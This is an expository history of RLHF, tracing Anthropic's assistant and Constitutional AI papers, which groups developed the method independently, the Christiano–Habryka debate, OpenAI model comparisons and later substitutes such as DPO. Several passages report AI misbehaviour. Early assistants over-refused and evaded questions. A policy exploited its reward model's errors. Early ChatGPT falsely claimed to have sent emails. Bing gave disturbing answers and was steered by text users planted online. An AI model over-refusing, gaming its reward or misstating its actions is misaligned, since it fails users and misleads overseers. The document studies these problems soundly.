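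### Prompting, imitation and preferences

In Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues compared methods simpler than reinforcement learning for making an assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless", goals that DeepMind later adapted for Sparrow. They tested seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to see which methods improved most with size.

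The simplest method was a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time the model is used, so the team also developed context distillation. This trains a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicts with it:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\left[p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right]$$

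Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy. Distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the original model predicts 64 next, and distillation trains the copy to predict it too. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to produce such lists, but does not predict that new text will start at 64.

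Prompting worked better on larger models. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text, but the trend appeared to reverse with it. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

The team then compared imitation models with reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models. An imitation model learned only from good answers, and the researchers counted the answer to which it assigned a higher probability as its choice. A reward model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as the 2017 paper.

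Reward models were much better than imitation learning at picking the better answer on tasks with degrees of quality, such as judging summaries, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, such as judging whether code passes its tests. Askell and colleagues found this fairly intuitive, because imitation has to either discard all but the best examples or copy mediocre ones.

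These experiments measured how well models recognize good answers, not how well they write them. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to benefit too, because a policy can hardly learn to produce good answers if its reward model cannot recognize them.

They also found a way to use less human feedback. Before training reward models on the final task, they trained them on millions of pairs from public websites, such as popular and unpopular answers on Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia pages before and after someone removed vandalism. This helped the larger models most when they had only a few hundred comparisons for the final task, even if that task had little in common with the websites.

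### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a complete RLHF system. Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. They did this in two separate tasks:

- For helpfulness, they asked for assistance with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response.
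- For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which the team then treated as the worse one.

The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked the quality of their writing rather than their agreement. Workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarization work.

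The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger reward models were better at handling a mixture of the two. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on their data collection. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data rarely showed how to handle a harmful request well because workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful response. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain its objections and perhaps talk the user out of a harmful plan. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

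### Weekly retraining and capability tests

To keep the reward model accurate as responses improved, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks, had workers talk to the new policies, and added their comparisons to the data. OpenAI and DeepMind had also collected new judgments on improved models, but Anthropic did so on a regular schedule for a general assistant.

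To check that the benefit did not come only from more data, the researchers trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only comparisons from the first round. The other used equal shares of first-round comparisons, comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and comparisons from the weekly policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. The test shows that better responses made better training data, but it does not separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of best-of-n sampling.

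After RLHF, small models did worse on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. RLHF also improved large models that had already been given extra training on Python code, though giving those models a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training barely reduced the performance of large models. OpenAI had reported an "alignment tax", or loss of performance, for InstructGPT, but on a partly different set of tests. Anthropic's small models may have done worse partly because nearly all the human feedback was on responses from the 52-billion-parameter models.

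### Reward and distance from the starting model

The team also noticed that, for much of the training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. For example, a policy that had gained 1 point at a divergence of 4 would have gained about 2 points at 16 and 3 at 36.

Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small change to the policy, of size $\delta$. The divergence is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had yet optimized the starting model for it:

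$$D_{KL} \approx a\,\delta^2, \qquad \Delta r \approx b\,\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{a}}\sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the gain in reward, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The pattern suggests that most RLHF training makes fairly small changes to a model. The researchers speculated that while the pattern holds, training may be focusing the model on abilities it already has rather than teaching it new ones. This resembles OpenAI's idea that RLHF "unlocked" abilities in GPT-3.

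The researchers also tested for the overoptimization that OpenAI had found in its 2020 summarization work. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave it higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that reward model's errors. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

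### What Anthropic kept and changed

Bai and colleagues wrote that their reinforcement learning followed the approach of Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including PPO and a KL penalty. They used the reward model's score directly as the reward and admitted there was "no good reason" for this except that earlier work had done it. Christiano and Leike commented on a draft. Amodei led the work to build and test the reinforcement learning system, and Brown led the engineering.

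The table is based on the paper's own comparison with InstructGPT.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers | Context distillation |
| Largest reward model | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Training for harmlessness | None | Separate comparisons |
| Original training text mixed in during reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
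| Weekly updates to the models that workers judged | No | Yes |

Anthropic had all five parts of the recipe in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, but its KL penalty had very little effect. The team multiplied the divergence by 0.001 before subtracting it from the reward. The divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

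### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. The researchers wanted to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to stop their assistant from evading sensitive questions. They also wanted to state the assistant's goals in a short list that people could read, which is impossible with tens of thousands of separate human choices.

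Their "constitution" consisted of two sets of 16 principles, one for each stage of training.

1. A model already trained by RLHF to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer according to a principle, and rewrites it. If it first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the criticism might mention privacy and the new answer would advise against it. The model repeats this up to four times, and the team uses the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model.
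2. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful request, and another language model judges which better follows a principle. These judgments train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

In the second stage, the reward model learns from the judge's confidence as well as its choice. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, these are rescaled to add up to 1, and the reward model learns that A has a 75% chance of being better. This worked much better than treating every choice as certain.

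Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained the reward model on 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They therefore wrote that their method "partially replaces" RLHF. People also chose the principles, and the model that produced the first answers had been trained on human feedback.

Crowd workers found the new assistant less harmful than earlier ones that were about as helpful, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers told these workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The workers whose judgments had trained the older assistant had no such instruction. Too much training caused problems such as harsh replies or stock phrases telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

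Human preferences probably make up a smaller part of Claude's training now than they did in 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as one stage in training modern language models in general, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it is used mainly for style and subtle preferences.

### The unreleased Claude

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) stated that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo dated the decision to that summer, when the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training the chatbot. Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. Amodei suspected he had made the right decision, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

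OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said the delay had probably gained the world "a few months" but had also probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

The evidence for Anthropic's motives comes from the company itself, and a small startup could have had other reasons to wait. Anthropic's ability to build such a chatbot is better documented. The April 2022 paper, published more than seven months before ChatGPT came out, describes a working general assistant trained with RLHF.

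## How independent the lines of work were

By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had each built a system with all five parts of the recipe. All three employed people who had co-written the 2017 paper, so their systems were not three independent discoveries. Groups without that link had only some of the parts, though they had a few of them first.

The table gives the date of the first publication in each line of work to include the part. A dash means the group did not use it.

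| Group | Reward learned from human judgments | Reinforcement learning against it | Pretrained language model | KL penalty | Open-ended use | Stated motive | 2017 authors in the group | How it cited the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour's group | 2011 (simulated expert) | 2011 (policy search) | – | – | – | Easier robot programming | None | Came earlier |
| Heidelberg | 2018 | 2018 | – | – | – | Cheaper training data | None | As an example, and as the model for one experiment |
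| Darmstadt | 2018 (simulated user), 2019 (people) | 2018 | Sept 2019 (reward model only) | – | – | Summaries people like better | None | As an example in 2018, not at all in Sept 2019 |
| MIT | – | July 2019 (on a formula) | July 2019 (small dialogue model) | Nov 2016 (with Google Brain) | July 2019 | Better conversation | None | As an example of what "does not scale" |
| Google (LaMDA) | Jan 2022 | – | Jan 2022 | – | Jan 2022 | Better and safer conversation | None | Not at all |
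| OpenAI | June 2017 | June 2017 | Sept 2019 | Sept 2019 | Jan 2022 | Safety, later also products | Christiano, Amodei, Brown, later Leike | As a foundation |
| DeepMind | June 2017 | June 2017 | March 2022 | March 2022 | Sept 2022 | Safety | Leike, Martic, Legg | As a foundation |
| Anthropic | Dec 2021 | April 2022 | Dec 2021 | April 2022 | Dec 2021 | Safety | Amodei, Brown | As a foundation |

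As the last three columns show, the same three companies gave safety as their main motive, employed some of the 2017 paper's authors and treated the paper as a foundation, so they belong to one line of work. Heidelberg and Darmstadt are not fully independent of each other either, because the Darmstadt researchers set out to improve on the Heidelberg method.

### The parts one by one

Several groups learned rewards from human judgments, including comparisons, well before 2017. Besides the robotics research, Böhm and colleagues listed studies from 2013 onwards in which researchers trained models to predict people's scores for summaries, mainly to find a better way to evaluate summaries. Iryna Gurevych, one of Böhm's co-authors, had co-written two of these studies, in 2017 and 2018, so the Darmstadt group could build a learned reward on its own earlier work.

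Translation researchers also already had models that predicted the quality of a translation, which human editors used to judge how much correction to expect. Kreutzer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet used such predictions to train a translation system directly, although it was possible in principle. Several groups therefore clearly discovered the first part of the recipe independently, and the 2017 team did not claim it as their own.

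Groups at Heidelberg (2018), Darmstadt (2019) and OpenAI (2019) then used reinforcement learning to train text systems on rewards learned from people. They were only partly independent. The Heidelberg and Darmstadt researchers knew of the Atari experiments, and by September 2019 the OpenAI team knew of most of the academic work. Ziegler and colleagues listed projects from Heidelberg, Darmstadt, MIT, Amazon and Facebook as related research.

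The step from games to text does look independent, because the academics were already working on text. Gao and colleagues described a 2017 summarization system that Christian Meyer, an APRIL co-author, had helped develop. It asked users to mark the important word pairs in draft summaries, and needed up to 350 marks from a simulated user. APRIL replaced these marks with comparisons. The Darmstadt group could have reached that idea from its own earlier work and the academic literature on preferences, without the Atari paper.

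The pretrained language model came from work outside preference learning, and these groups used it to different degrees. Böhm's team used BERT but left it unchanged, partly because training it on long articles would have taken too much computing power. The MIT bots used an older kind of network, trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Jaques and colleagues knew transformers were a powerful alternative but preferred a design they hoped would later let them train on whole conversations as well as single replies.

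The KL penalty has a single origin in this history, since OpenAI took it from Jaques and her co-authors. But Jaques and colleagues placed it in a family of methods that includes trust region policy optimization, the algorithm that the 2017 team used for its simulated robots. That algorithm keeps each new policy close to the previous one, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. OpenAI's researchers might well have made this change themselves without the earlier work.

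Open-ended use is the least distinctive part, because people had long built chatbots to talk about anything. Google published LaMDA in January 2022, the same month OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default, so neither could have copied the other's finished system. Both companies had used human judgments to improve a large pretrained model for general use. This counts as a multiple discovery if the method need not include reinforcement learning.

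### Whether outsiders combined all five parts

Five of the groups in the table had no 2017 authors, and none of those five combined all five parts before ChatGPT. Meta's SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3, two other chatbots from 2022, did not combine them either. Glaese and colleagues compared both chatbots with Sparrow and noted that neither they nor LaMDA used reinforcement learning. BlenderBot 3 collected yes-or-no feedback on each reply and suggestions for a better one. Neither its developers nor LaMDA's, at Google, asked people to choose between replies for training. A less prominent or unpublished project could have combined more of the parts.

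Outsiders had nevertheless published every part of the recipe by September 2019. The MIT bots were pretrained models tuned for open-ended conversation with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but their reward was a formula. Two months later, the Darmstadt group had a reward model trained on people's ratings. Combining the two papers would have produced a rough version of the whole recipe, though deciding that the parts belonged together was also part of the work. That version would probably have worked badly with MIT's small dialogue model.

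The outsiders get more credit under a looser definition. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic thought the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a preference model on it and training the policy by reinforcement learning. By that standard, researchers at Heidelberg had the method in 2018 and researchers at Darmstadt had it in 2019, both on narrow tasks. This definition describes the technique adequately but omits its use in a general assistant, which made it commercially important.

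### Habryka's test

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the value of the Anthropic example in an online debate with Christiano in early 2023. He argued that no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system, and he did not count Anthropic because a substantial part of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams in organizations that did not grow out of Christiano's own and were less influenced by Christiano's opinions.

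DeepMind's work was not independent of OpenAI's, because three DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper and Irving brought his experience from OpenAI. DeepMind's results show that the method worked at a second company, but they add little evidence that a second company would have found it on its own.

The three university groups pass as organizations, since none of them employed Christiano's co-authors. Their intellectual debts differ:

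- The Heidelberg researchers followed the 2017 paper only for the less successful of their two reward models.
- The Darmstadt summarization group drew more on Heidelberg and on the older academic field, from which the 2017 team had borrowed too.
- Jaques's work on the KL penalty is older than the 2017 paper, and her MIT team preferred a different kind of feedback.

MIT is the clearest case of independence, but it is also the university group that did not learn a reward from people's judgments. None of the three met Habryka's criterion of a laboratory that was building more capable general models and had set up RLHF independently. The published record contains no example of such a laboratory before ChatGPT.

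Christiano did not think this meant nobody else would have used RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman, he said, already worked on reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced. He saw Schulman as another researcher motivated by safety, who might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

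Shared staff shows how a method spread, but not that other people were unable to develop it. A company that can hire someone with experience has little reason to have its own employees work out the same method from scratch. Once Irving had joined DeepMind, nobody could observe what its language researchers would have done without him. Habryka's test is therefore good for rejecting weak evidence of independence, but if few groups pass it, that is only weak evidence that the technique depended on a few people.

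Google's LaMDA team is the most informative case because it had a very large model, paid raters and a strong interest in better replies, yet chose imitation and ranking over reinforcement learning. This supports Habryka's view that RLHF was not an obvious choice, even for a company that had everything needed to use it. It also fits Christiano's guess that if companies had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

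### What research on multiple discoveries can add

The general reply is based on Merton's idea that a discovery made by one person is often one that others would have made too if that person had not published first. Brooke explains that Merton saw support for this in scientists' concern for priority, which he thought showed that they expected rivals to make the same discoveries. Merton (1963) also pointed out that people as different as lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly noticed that multiple discoveries occur.

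Merton's best examples of independent discovery are those in which influence was impossible. The 18th-century English scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without access to his work, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. No case in the history of RLHF rules out influence as clearly. The nearest is Christiano's 2015 blog post, but the earlier academic papers were public, and he could have picked up the idea indirectly.

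Critics of lists of multiples usually object that many of the paired discoveries are not really the same. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 cases drew heavy criticism for being imprecise about this. The objection has some force here. TAMER, the Heidelberg translation system and InstructGPT are all the same discovery if it is defined as "training a machine on human approval", and the multiple then covers more than a decade. But only one connected group of researchers developed the five-part recipe. Both descriptions of the discovery are accurate, so a count of discoveries means little without a definition.

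Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, tried to identify multiples more systematically. His method looks for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same parentheses, assuming that such papers refer to the same idea. According to Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, this produced 10,927 pairs from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. The paired papers tended to have similar wording and to appear around the same time, often one after the other in the same issue of a journal. Editors sometimes arrange papers that way to acknowledge a joint discovery. Clancy adds that the data are less useful for estimating how common multiples are.

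Citations alone would be misleading for preference-based fine-tuning. Kreutzer and colleagues put TAMER and the 2017 paper in the same parentheses, although they are eight years apart and use different kinds of feedback. Menick and colleagues grouped the 2017 paper with OpenAI's language papers of 2019 and 2020, which share authors with it and build on it. Bikard's method requires frequent joint citation, so single examples like these would not be enough to pair two papers, but they show why one also has to check dates and authors.

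Bikard's second idea, which compares simultaneous discoveries to human twins, is more useful here. Twins have nearly the same genes, so differences between them can show the effects of their surroundings. Comparing two teams with the same idea may similarly show what helps an idea succeed.

The September 2019 papers from Darmstadt and OpenAI are the most similar pair in this history. Both teams learned a reward from human judgments, used it for reinforcement learning and tested it on the same collection of news articles. The Darmstadt team reused another project's ratings, while OpenAI could pay for many more judgments of its own and train a large language model on them. OpenAI also kept much of its team together for a second project on summaries, while Yang Gao had already left the Darmstadt group for a university in London.

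Money and continuity probably account for much of what happened next. But although the Darmstadt and OpenAI versions were similar, OpenAI's also had the KL penalty and a pretrained policy, so we cannot tell how far the Darmstadt version would have gone with OpenAI's budget.

### Common causes and borrowing

Teams may do similar work because they learn from one another, or because they all get the same new tools at once. Shared tools explain much of the similarity in the work up to 2019.

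Deep reinforcement learning is the clearest common cause. The Christiano and Heidelberg teams began their papers with some of the same recent successes in games, and both observed that games have a clearly specified reward. Christiano's team then asked how to train agents without such a reward, while the Heidelberg team asked how to train translation systems on human ratings. Christiano's team also saw its project as part of a wider trend, citing researchers who, in 2016 and 2017, had scaled up methods for learning rewards from demonstrations or for imitating experts with large neural networks.

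Pretrained models came next, with BERT and GPT-2 appearing within months of each other. By September 2019, Darmstadt had used BERT and OpenAI had used GPT-2. Larger models later made general assistants a practical subject of research. Askell and colleagues wrote that alignment researchers had once had an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, because no highly capable general-purpose AI was available to study. The arrival of these models helps explain why OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic worked on assistants at around the same time, whatever each company had learned from the others.

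Crowd labour explains less about the timing, because researchers could hire online workers long before 2017. Crowd labour and short clips made the experiments affordable. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but estimated that this took less than ten times as much human time.

Borrowing accounts for more of the work after 2019, and for most of the final combination. Companies and universities also borrowed from each other. OpenAI borrowed from Akrour, Wilson and Jaques, and Heidelberg borrowed from the 2017 paper. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, used simultaneous discoveries to show that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic findings from places outside the commercial centres of their field. The 2017 paper might be an example, since it cites nothing from Heidelberg's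 translation group, although OpenAI's language team was citing that group by 2019.

The similarities among the companies in 2022 came more from direct contact. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, both of which answered questions using evidence from the web, appeared about three months apart. Menick and colleagues called the two projects partly concurrent, and DeepMind had begun its own before WebGPT came out. But the DeepMind team followed OpenAI's published method and had Irving as a supervisor, so the projects were less independent than their dates and methods alone suggest.

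## When the technique would have arrived without the 2017 work

Few groups came close to inventing RLHF independently before ChatGPT, but that doesn't tell us how long it would have taken one of them to succeed. The answer depends on which work we assume never happened. If the 2017 paper were the only thing missing, Christiano would probably have published something similar soon afterwards, since he had been writing about the idea since 2015. A more informative assumption is that no safety researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind worked on human feedback, so that there were no Atari experiments, no language team under Irving and no InstructGPT. The question is then how long after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a company would have offered an assistant trained with RLHF.

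### The debate of early 2023

In January 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Some people worried about AI risk thought that he and his colleagues had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. It would matter more as models improved, but by then more people would have had a reason to develop it. He also started from the expectation that safety researchers' accidental contribution to progress would usually be small, because they are a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

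Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and he took ChatGPT's success as confirmation. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and wrote that no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up RLHF in the year and a half between the two. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which makes the lack of rivals more striking. But Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also become much more capable in that time.

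Habryka also complained that safety researchers were inconsistent, because they had told him their work on RLHF mattered since it might otherwise not happen, and now said others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had never expected RLHF to go undiscovered, and that others would have developed it once it became commercially important. He said his team's earlier work let researchers start on the harder problems that follow, and gave companies a cleaner method than the hacks they might otherwise have used. He thus conceded that the work brought RLHF forward, but he and Habryka disagreed about how much that mattered.

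Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He was not estimating how much later RLHF itself would have arrived. The technique could have arrived two years later and delayed powerful AI by only days if companies had made do with something else in the meantime.

Habryka and Christiano gave larger estimates for ChatGPT. Habryka thought its release had added about $10 billion to total AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. Christiano estimated that without the release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI and partly because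 he feared a race between Microsoft and Google.

One can learn little about RLHF from these figures without deciding how much of ChatGPT's effect to credit to it. Habryka thought it deserved at least half the credit. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the chatbot to imitate good dialogues. He gave more weight to the conversational format, the easy access, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He wrote that people would have noticed sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out, which was in March 2023.

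The main question is whether a substitute would have worked. Habryka thought that good example dialogues would take much more work to produce, and that imitation would give a company less control over what its chatbot said, especially on controversial subjects. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

### Schulman's team

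Christiano thought John Schulman was the most likely person to have invented the technique otherwise. Manke, who interviewed Schulman for the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that he led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Patel asked him how ChatGPT came about in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview. Schulman was not convinced after GPT-2 that language models would change everything, but he moved his team's work to them after GPT-3. The team worked on WebGPT, a question-answering system, and concluded that its successor should hold conversations because people want to ask follow-up questions. The team built that successor on GPT-3.5 and was soon excited by how well it helped with programming.

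Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning and had a team, and he says GPT-3 made him switch. The reasons he gave Patel for working on chat were practical. This fits Christiano's description of a researcher who wanted to make useful things, though it does not rule out the safety motives that Habryka saw in him.

However, Schulman's team did not work in isolation from Christiano's. Schulman described instruction following as OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort at the time. That effort had grown out of Christiano's old team, and its data went into ChatGPT. The 2022 work therefore shows that from mid-2020 OpenAI had people with the skills and interest to try reinforcement learning on language models, but not what Schulman would have done without Christiano's team.

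Patel also asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. A model has trouble matching even good human answers exactly, because they may be unlike anything it can write. Without reinforcement learning, the outsider would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's own answers and training it on the corrected versions. Schulman called this "non-trivial" and said it would look a bit like reinforcement learning.

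Some of ChatGPT's improvements had little to do with the training algorithm. Schulman said labelers had found it hard to define a helpful text completion, but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation. Early versions also claimed to have sent emails or offered to order a car. About 30 examples explaining that the model couldn't do such things fixed this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

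I would not read too much into one recollection, but it is hard to dismiss.

 

### Two OpenAI models compared

In 2022, OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Comparing the two comes close to a direct test. Christiano thought the difference was modest, based on comparisons he had seen. Scale published one such comparison, *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* Scale had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had a reason to present that model well.

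The comparison of the two models had mixed results. When the prompt included four worked examples, the older model was slightly better at sorting Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. Without examples, the newer model scored more than 30% higher than the older one, about matching the older model's score with examples. In a sample of 100, Scale's workers also preferred the newer model's explanations of its choices about 75% of the time. The newer model could write rhyming verse, which the older one mostly could not. But it was wordy, and its summaries of 60 articles were about 65% longer than the older model's.

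Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University found less of a difference. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, they tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets for tasks such as judging the tone of a review or finding names in a text. They concluded that text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. One of these was deciding whether sentences have the same meaning, although the paper elsewhere lists text-davinci-003 as the best model on that task when the prompt contains no examples.

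| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, four examples in the prompt (Scale) | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| Laptop reviews, no examples (Ye and colleagues) | 86.4% correct | 83.8% correct |
| Laptop reviews, three examples (Ye and colleagues) | 85.4% correct | 85.9% correct |
| Average length of a one-sentence summary (Scale) | 23 words | 42 words |

Tests like these are a poor guide to what makes a good assistant. In the Fudan experiments, code-davinci-002, the model OpenAI had fine-tuned to make text-davinci-002, scored 97% on the laptop reviews when given three examples, though on a sample of only 100. By that measure, neither kind of further training was worth doing. Ye and colleagues thought RLHF served to make responses more human-like rather than to improve performance on such tasks.

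Scale's result without examples is more relevant, because ordinary users type a request and expect an answer. On that evidence, "modest" fairly describes the difference for programmers who write careful prompts, but probably understates it for the public. The comparison is also not a clean test of reinforcement learning. According to its documentation, OpenAI generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two may have learned from different data.

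RLHF already existed when OpenAI developed text-davinci-002, and the team that collected the model's ratings had spent years learning how to work with labelers. Still, training a model to imitate the best-rated answers, as OpenAI did here, is a much simpler idea than RLHF, and Google had paid people to rate LaMDA's replies without following OpenAI's method.

### The early Bing chatbot

These comparisons also rely on average scores on ordinary tasks, which reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known by its internal name, Sydney. Users soon reported wrong answers and disturbing conversations. On 19 February, Willison summarized a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model that had not yet gone through the RLHF used for ChatGPT, and had then hurried to get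 ahead of Google.

Habryka thought that if Gwern was right, the next best method would have produced a chatbot like Bing, too badly behaved to sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Bing with RLHF.

Later disclosures support part of the guess. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI showed Microsoft a model significantly more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing used GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. None of this establishes whether the Bing model had gone through RLHF.

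Even if Bing had been trained without reinforcement learning, it would be weak evidence against imitation in general. Another participant in the debate noted that Bing often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which were trained without reinforcement learning, did not. That suggests poor training data or a rushed job. Habryka found this plausible but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Bing with much worse failures than ChatGPT. Bing also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted text online to steer it.

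RLHF did not guarantee good behaviour either. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used everything OpenAI had developed for instruction following and were impressive, but sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers. A badly behaved GPT-4 in early 2023 could therefore have had too little RLHF rather than none. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix Christiano had in mind.

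### Substitutes that came later

Since 2022, developers have replaced parts of RLHF one at a time. The simplest replacement for reinforcement learning is rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. RLHF Book describes instruction tuning, reward modeling and then rejection sampling as the simplest complete path from a pretrained model to one tuned on preferences.

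A short calculation shows both the appeal and the limits of picking the best answer. If the answers are independent and their scores never tie, the best of $n$ will on average rank at

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the way up the range of answers the model might write. The best of 4 beats 80% of them on average, the best of 16 beats 94%, and the best of 64 beats 98.5%. Most of the gain comes early, and each further step costs far more computing power. The ranking is also only as good as the reward model. For GopherCite, choosing the best of 64 answers had improved results more than reinforcement learning did.

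Direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model as well. It starts from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which OpenAI's researchers had used to check their training in 2019. That formula gives the best policy for any reward. Solving it for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so $c(x)$ cancels out:

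$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\rho(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\rho(B\mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log ratio to 5 for answer A and lowered it to −5 for answer B. Then $d$ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the policy itself implies a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices.

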